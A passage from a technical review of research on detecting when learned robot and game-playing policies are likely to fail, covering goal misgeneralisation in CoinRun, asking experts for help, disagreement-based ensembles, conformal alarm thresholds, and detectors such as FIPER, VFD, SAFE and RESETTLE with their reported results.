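Trinh and colleagues' results come from one game and one training algorithm, with an expert available at every step. Several of the same researchers then built a larger benchmark, described in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). In it, a "novice" policy trained under one set of conditions runs under another, where it can hand control to an expert. The 19 environments are 11 video games, three grid worlds and five simulated robot-arm tasks. Each step under the expert's control incurs a penalty, and the final measure combines results for a range of penalties.

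None of the 23 methods did best in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, at a rate chosen in advance, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The action-based scores significantly outperformed Deep-SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, the reverse of the CoinRun result. That comparison may have been unfair to Deep-SVDD, because according to the appendix the detector handed over control when the anomaly score was *low*, which is backwards. This could be only an error in the text.

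Danesh and colleagues also trained helpers with access to the expert and the test conditions. In 15 of the 19 environments, helpers that received the raw observations did better than those that received only the novice's features or action probabilities. This suggests that a network trained only to act often lacks easily usable information about when it needs help, and that the problem is not limited to the coin example.

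However, the benchmark does not test for wrong goals. Its games change from easy to hard levels, and its robot tasks introduce new objects and colours. It includes CoinRun, but with harder levels rather than a moved coin. The novice mostly fails because it lacks skill, which should favour action-based scores. These scores performed nearly as well as the trained helpers in a climbing game and in a grid world where one wrong step leads into lava, but they fell well short in all five robot-arm tasks.

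### Keeping more than one goal in play

If a trained policy contains only one goal, an engineer can try to make the learner keep several. Ordinary ensembles rarely keep several goals, because each member tends to learn the simplest pattern that fits the data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on images of cows in grass and camels in sand. The classifier could succeed by recognising either the animal or the background, and only an image such as a cow in a desert would distinguish these two patterns.

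Their method trains one network with several outputs. Every output must classify the training images correctly, but on unlabelled images from the new conditions, training pushes the outputs' predictions towards statistical independence. The method then selects the images on which the outputs disagree most to be labelled, and uses those labels to choose the most accurate output. On problems where a misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, the method did better with four of these labels than two ordinary ways of retraining did with 128.

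Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, use a similar idea to improve uncertainty itself. They train a first model normally, then a second that fits the same data but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on examples from outside the training conditions. For two possible answers, the penalty is

−ln(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the models give to the first answer. If both give it 90%, the penalty is 1.71. If one gives it 90% and the other 10%, the penalty is 0.20. Each model can still be confident and wrong, but their average is now uncertain wherever they differ.

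Both methods were designed for classification. They also need examples of the new conditions in advance, such as images of a coin in the middle of a level. Models trained to disagree may disagree about a harmless difference, such as background colour, which would cause false alarms.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the game itself, using a proprietary algorithm called ACE. The agent first explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any rewards. ACE compared images from these levels with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent then pursued the average of the two. In another version, a person chose between the candidates after looking at one typical image for each, and the agent trained further on the chosen reward.

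| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

The first two rows show that the ordinary agent got the coin mostly by happening to run into it. ACE identified the ambiguity, and one answer from a person resolved it. But the final agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and Armstrong and colleagues did not test whether disagreement between the two rewards predicts which attempts will fail.

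When a policy is trained on several candidate rewards, the spread of its actions can express uncertainty about the goal. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy on a weighted set of reward functions. In a simple test with one-dimensional actions, the policy chose the best action for each reward function in proportion to that function's weight. The candidates still have to include the right goal and differ from one another. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied models that score a language model's answers and found that they disagreed more on unfamiliar data if they came from separate pretraining runs. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network were not diverse enough, and robot ensembles built that way may have the same problem.

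The most direct remedy is to include training levels in which the intended goal and the wrong one require different behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent ran past it far less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then handled coins placed anywhere.

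Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that including a small share of training levels where the coin is not at the end doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to seek the coin. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the coin is elsewhere in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible result may produce that agent.

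Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on levels where it falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. For an agent that ignores the coin, those are levels where the coin is not in its usual place. In their grid-world tests, this method reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it. The method also requires access to levels where the intended goal and the wrong goal lead to different behaviour. Where no such level is available before deployment, they point to Trinh and colleagues' approach of having the agent ask an expert. However, an agent trained only on levels where both goals lead to the same behaviour may not ask until it has passed the coin.

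## How well does the signal work when a robot acts on it?

A robot that stops or asks for help when its uncertainty is high needs a threshold. Thakur and colleagues' pendulum controller uses a multiple of its average uncertainty in training. Many recent failure detectors instead use *conformal calibration*, in which the engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and the threshold is calculated from a set of successful rollouts, with no need for recorded failures.

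### From a score to an alarm

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Choose δ, the highest acceptable probability of an alarm during a successful rollout.
2. Run the robot until it has succeeded *M* times, and record the highest uncertainty score in each of these rollouts.
3. Sort the *M* values from lowest to highest. The threshold is the value in position (*M* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. In later rollouts, raise an alarm the first time the score exceeds the threshold.

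With *M* = 19 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th value. If the robot then succeeds again in the same conditions, the highest score in this rollout is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it takes one of the top two places, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/20, or 10%.

This argument holds for any score, even an uninformative one, because it concerns only successful rollouts. A score of random numbers would also have a 10% false-alarm rate, but would detect only about 10% of failures of the same length.

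The guarantee is also weak when there are few successes. With ten, the lowest possible δ is 1/11, or about 9%, and a target of 5% needs at least 19 successes. The guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate for a particular set can be higher than δ. If the threshold is the highest of ten values, about one calibration set in nine gives a true false-alarm rate above 20%, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11.

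The most important assumption is that later rollouts come from the same conditions as the calibration rollouts. If someone moves the camera, the scores may rise even in rollouts that succeed, and the guarantee no longer applies. Yet changes like this are a common reason for wanting an alarm.

Uncertainty also tends to vary over a rollout, so a single threshold can be too high at the start and too low later. A *conformal band* instead uses a threshold that varies by step. Half the calibration rollouts determine the average score at each step, and the other half determine how far above that average to set the threshold. The guarantee still covers the whole rollout.

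A simpler method sets each step's threshold at a percentile of the scores for that step, but this loses the guarantee. If a successful rollout had an independent 10% chance of exceeding the threshold at each of ten steps, it would have a 65% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

### Requiring two signs of trouble

The tests with altered inputs showed that an unfamiliar scene is often harmless. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid false alarms in such scenes with a detector called FIPER. Römer was also the first author of the later work on velocity-field disagreement.

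FIPER scores how unfamiliar an observation is by applying random network distillation to the policy's internal representation of it. It also computes action-chunk entropy (ACE), which is high when the sampled actions are widely scattered. It sums each score over a window of recent decisions and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time. Both are required because a policy that can handle an unfamiliar scene should not scatter its actions much, and brief scatter in a familiar scene may only mean that there are several good options.

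The joint alarm goes off only when both scores are high, so any rollout that triggers it would also trigger each alarm separately. If each alarm has a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, the joint alarm does too. An alarm that goes off when either score is high could have a rate of up to 20%.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two physical ones. Many of the rollouts had altered objects or starting positions. The table gives averages over the five tasks. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two columns before it, so a detector that always or never raises an alarm scores 50%.

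| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Constant | 59% | 87% | 73% |
| Both scores high | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 78% |
| Both scores high | Separate for each step | 91% | 65% | 78% |
| Either score high | Constant | 93% | 43% | 68% |
| Either score high | Conformal band | 98% | 18% | 58% |
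| Either score high | Separate for each step | 100% | 5% | 53% |

Requiring both scores for an alarm greatly reduced false alarms with every type of threshold, but caused some failures to be missed. The main results use a separate threshold for each step, which raised alarms after 30% of the maximum episode length on average, compared with 47% for the band. But the conformal guarantee does not cover per-step thresholds, and 35% of successful rollouts triggered an alarm even though the targets were 1% to 10%.

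The band's false alarm rate, 16%, also exceeded its targets. Many of the test rollouts came from altered conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. The researchers also used the same successful rollouts to train the unfamiliarity score and to set its threshold. A network usually makes smaller errors on its own training data, so the threshold may be too low.

The next table gives the balanced accuracy for each task. The last column is the best result among four other detectors.

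| Task | Test rollouts | FIPER | ACE alone | Unfamiliarity alone | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 66% | 65% | 59% | 67% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 73% | 73% | 70% | 75% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 300 | 71% | 71% | 55% | 71% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (physical) | 20 | 85% | 82% | 72% | 67% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (physical) | 20 | 96% | 80% | 80% | 92% |

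FIPER had the highest average, 78%, compared with 74% for ACE alone and 69% for logpZO, the best of the other detectors. But on the simulated tasks, adding the unfamiliarity score to ACE made almost no difference, and another detector always did at least as well as FIPER. FIPER's lead comes from the physical tasks, which had only 20 test rollouts each. In the chair task, FIPER left 93% of successes undisturbed and ACE alone left 60%, a difference of about four rollouts.

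Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks. This makes all the figures somewhat optimistic, but it affects the comparison between methods less.

A robot may have to begin a task before any warning is possible. In some rollouts of the rope task, the researchers had twisted the rope around its own axis. The rope looked normal at first but sprang back once the robot had laid down one end.

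### Alarms based on disagreement between policies

In 2026, Römer and colleagues tested velocity-field disagreement (VFD) as an alarm for large policies. For each task, they took the highest score from each of 20 successful rollouts, or ten on a physical arm, and set a constant threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores. About 10% of successful rollouts should therefore trigger an alarm.

Their results show how much this rate can change. Calibration and testing used the same conditions in Push-T, the simulated task with the T-shaped object. In one part of LIBERO-Plus, the camera had moved since calibration.

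| Score | False alarms, Push-T | Failures detected, Push-T | False alarms, moved camera | Failures detected, moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 11% | 38% | 46% | 90% |
| ACE | 14% | 23% | 26% | 73% |
| STAC | 3% | 13% | 37% | 72% |
| logpZO | 13% | about 19% | 68% | 99% |
| Random network distillation | 14% | 15% | 78% | 100% |

The false-alarm rates on Push-T were close to the target, but all the scores missed most of the failures. With the moved camera, the scores detected most failures but also disturbed many successful rollouts. The two tests used different policies and tasks, so the camera may not explain the whole difference. Still, alarms rose most for logpZO and random network distillation, which measure only how unfamiliar the observation is.

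VFD had a balanced accuracy of 72% averaged over Push-T, LIBERO-Plus and the physical arm, compared with 64% for logpZO, the next best method. VFD raised no false alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for random network distillation. These figures imply that VFD detected about 63% of failures and the other two about 70%, so VFD's advantage came entirely from raising fewer false alarms.

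The physical test had 152 rollouts with unfamiliar objects in the background, such as fruit or a pan, and 85 succeeded. VFD's balanced accuracy was 73% with two policies and 78% with four. Replacing the second policy with a noisy copy of the first lowered the two-policy figure to 68% at the best noise settings and to less than 46% at the strongest noise.

STAC and ACE, the two scores that need no extra training, did no better than 54% on the arm. ACE had done much better in the FIPER tests, so a score that works for small single-task policies may not work for a large one.

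### What recorded failures add

A team that has recordings of failures can train a detector on them. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) is a small network that uses a policy's internal representations to distinguish failed rollouts from successful ones. During training, every step of a failed rollout is labeled a failure, including steps before anything went wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues train their detector only on the steps up to the mistake.

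Podolinsky and colleagues compared their detector with their own reimplementation of SAFE and with STAC, which needs no failure labels. The table gives their early-detection score, which is the average share of failures detected in time. Random alarms would score at most 20. "Familiar" means new attempts at tasks from the training set, and "new" means tasks the detectors had not trained on.

| Test | Podolinsky, familiar | SAFE, familiar | STAC, familiar | Podolinsky, new | SAFE, new | STAC, new |
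|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π0.5 policy | 75 | 76 | 34 | 48 | 35 | 36 |
| LIBERO, GR00T policy | 71 | 74 | 24 | 47 | 51 | 18 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 68 | 65 | 21 | 40 | 40 | 28 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of skill and object | 67 | 65 | 26 | 47 | 41 | 29 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 68 | 63 | 25 | 39 | 30 | 22 |
| Physical arm | 48 | 45 | – | 26 | 25 | – |

On familiar tasks in simulation, both trained detectors were at least twice as good as STAC. On new tasks they lost much of this advantage, and in one test SAFE did no better than STAC. On the physical arm, neither trained detector was much better than random alarms on new tasks. The detector from Podolinsky and colleagues had its largest lead over SAFE on new tasks, 13 points, with the π0.5 policy, but the score of 48 there had a standard deviation of 21 across sets of held-out tasks. Within LIBERO-X, it had no lead over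 SAFE on new tasks and a 9-point lead on new skills.

These tests did not include VFD, and Römer and colleagues left SAFE out of theirs because it needs recorded failures. The two sets of results also can't be compared directly, because balanced accuracy counts an alarm as fully correct even if it comes after the mistake. It is therefore still unclear whether a detector trained on failures works better than disagreement between policies.

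Labelling with Gemini cost Podolinsky and colleagues about one cent per failed rollout, and training their detector took seven seconds. Obtaining the failures is harder. Their data contain 1,258 failed rollouts from LIBERO-X and 254 from a physical arm. A simulator can produce failures safely, but the physical arm had to actually fail each time. Calibrating Cao, Crandall and Goodrich's self-assessment for a block-arranging arm also required trials with known outcomes.

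Recorded failures can also be used to set a threshold that limits both kinds of error. Podolinsky and colleagues used Learn-then-Test, which tests whether the calibration data give strong enough evidence, for each possible threshold, that the false-alarm rate is below one limit and the early-detection rate is above another. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the detector cannot meet the limits.

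This was tested in 14 runs on LIBERO-X with several limits. Depending on the limits, no threshold passed in four to seven of the runs. In the runs where one did, both limits always held on familiar tasks, and the false-alarm limit held on new tasks in 40–86% of them.

Ordinary conformal thresholds met their false-alarm targets in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new ones. The result on familiar tasks is consistent with the conformal guarantee, which limits only the average false-alarm rate across calibration sets, so individual sets can exceed the target. Learn-then-Test is stricter because it is designed to keep error rates within the limits for at least 90% of calibration sets.

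### What alarms and missed failures cost

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. If π is the share of rollouts that fail, Bayes' rule gives

P(failure | alarm) = π · *D* / (π · *D* + (1 − π) · *F*)

where *D* is the share of failures that trigger an alarm and *F* is the share of successes that do. With VFD's average rates of 63% and 19%, 77% of alarms are correct if half of all rollouts fail, but only 27% are correct if one in ten fails.

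Published figures can make a detector look better than it would be in everyday use. Podolinsky and colleagues derived guarantees that at least 58–71% of alarms would be correct, depending on the chosen limits. But about 58% of the rollouts in their LIBERO-X data failed anyway, so raising an alarm on every rollout would almost meet the weakest guarantee. If only one rollout in ten failed, the strongest guarantee would drop from 71% to about 17%.

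Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts at a task and would fail ten of them. Each alarm takes one minute of a person's time, and the person always prevents any failure that would have occurred. The table uses the average detection rates of VFD and logpZO and shows the total time lost, in minutes, for three possible amounts of time lost per missed failure.

| Policy for calling a person | Alarms | Missed failures | Total if a miss costs 2 minutes | Total if a miss costs 10 minutes | Total if a miss costs 60 minutes |
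|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 600 |
| VFD alarm | 23.4 | 3.7 | 31 | 60 | 245 |
| logpZO alarm | 44.8 | 3.0 | 51 | 75 | 225 |
| Every attempt | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

VFD is the best option only if a missed failure is as bad as losing about 4 to 21 minutes. Below that range, it is better to accept the failures, and above it, it is better to have a person check every attempt. Spilling some rice might fall within the range, but injuring someone would not. If responding to an alarm takes less than a minute, for example because the robot can correct itself, a detector with many false alarms becomes more useful.

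### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

Uncertainty can also guide data collection, where a false alarm costs only a less useful demonstration. Römer and colleagues designed a method called SAVE for this purpose. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the VFD score for many possible starting situations and average it for each task.
2. Choose tasks at random, with a higher probability for tasks with higher average uncertainty.
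3. For each chosen task, request a demonstration from its most uncertain starting situation.
4. Train the policies further on a mixture of old and new demonstrations.

The random choice in step 2 prevents one very uncertain task from using up the whole budget before the scores can change.

An experiment on a physical arm compared SAVE with three other ways of choosing demonstrations for three tasks: putting a bowl on a plate, stacking bowls, and putting a Lego brick in a drawer. After 150 demonstrations with each method, the average success rate was 47% with SAVE and 39% with random choice, the best of the alternatives.

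The other two methods did worse than random choice, with the lowest result at 22%. One selected visually varied scenes, and the other was SAVE with the GU score in place of VFD, so choosing by uncertainty does not help with every score. Each evaluation had only 30 rollouts, with partial credit for completing part of a task, so a difference of 8 percentage points is equivalent to two or three completed tasks.

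The simulated results are stronger. The table gives the average success rate over the last three rounds.

| Policy and benchmark | Random choice | SAVE with GU | SAVE with VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small policy, Push-T | 46% | 54% | 59% |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO Long | 53% | 61% | 66% |
| X-VLA, LIBERO Long | 45% | 49% | 53% |
| FastWAM, LIBERO Long | 65% | 71% | 75% |

With SmolVLA, SAVE needed half as many demonstrations as random choice to reach the same success rate. Most of the gain came from choosing which tasks to demonstrate, which added 11 percentage points, while choosing the starting situation within a task added about 3. This fits the earlier finding that VFD distinguishes tasks much better than attempts at the same task. Favouring the tasks with the fewest demonstrations might have achieved much of the gain, since the policies had started with demonstrations of only three of the ten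 tasks, but none of the comparison methods did this.

Push-T provides better evidence that uncertainty can identify useful starting situations, because it has only one task and its starting positions vary widely. SAVE raised the success rate there by 13 percentage points compared with random choice. It also beat the version with GU in nine of ten training runs.

### Correcting the robot during a task

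Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RESETTLE*, use uncertainty to trigger brief corrections that need no human help. At each decision, the policy generates two action chunks from different random numbers. If they differ by more than a threshold at two consecutive decisions, the system takes over for a single control step:

1. It searches successful demonstrations of the same task for the scene most similar to the current one.
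2. It calculates a movement towards the robot's position in that demonstration.
3. A trained network adjusts the movement to fit the current scene, within set limits.
4. The robot makes the movement, and the policy takes control again with a new observation.

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the disagreement on the policy's training data, so there is no conformal guarantee. Requiring two high values in a row filters out isolated peaks. If each decision independently had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, a rollout of 40 decisions would have an 87% chance of containing at least one high value, but only about a 9% chance of containing two in a row.

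Chen and colleagues measured how often this rule triggered for one policy, QwenPI, on the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus. It triggered in 78–100% of failed rollouts and in 9–43% of successful ones. Failed rollouts usually last longer, so they have more chances to trigger it. The rule also uses disagreement between samples from a single policy, which mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, so two equally good ways to grasp a cup could trigger a correction.

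Such a false alarm does little harm, because the correction lasts one control step and takes about 84 milliseconds to compute. Generating the second action chunk added no measurable delay. By comparison, a system that uses a vision-language model to monitor the robot and plan its recovery took 322 to 1,300 milliseconds on the same policy.

Corrections raised the overall success rate of all three policies that Chen and colleagues tested on LIBERO-Plus. The last two columns give the results when the arm started in an unusual pose.

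| Policy | All changes, without corrections | All changes, with corrections | Unusual starting pose, without | Unusual starting pose, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 49.3% | 58.0% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| π0.5 | 70.0% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| QwenPI | 80.2% | 84.6% | 61.0% | 82.4% |

On four physical tasks with 20 trials each, average performance rose from 67% to 79% for QwenPI and from 86% to 93% for another policy, VLAct. Three of the tasks are scored only on complete successes, and the improvement on each was one to three trials. The fourth, which uses a spoon, is scored with partial credit for each completed stage.

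These comparisons measure the combined effect of the trigger and the correction. The largest gains came when the arm started in an unusual pose, where moving it towards a demonstrated pose might help even if the correction were poorly timed. As with the CoinRun agent's requests for help, a comparison with equally frequent corrections at random moments would be a fairer test of the uncertainty signal.

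Podolinsky and colleagues also demonstrated corrections after an alarm. In one example, their system paused a physical robot that was about to miss a toy mushroom and moved the gripper towards the mushroom, which the robot then grasped. They do not report how often such corrections work.

RESETTLE does not detect errors that a policy makes consistently. If QwenPI maps an instruction to the wrong object and both action chunks move towards it, the chunks differ little and RESETTLE makes no correction. Chen and colleagues suggest adding signals of task progress and physical contact to detect such errors, which would require more sensing and computation.
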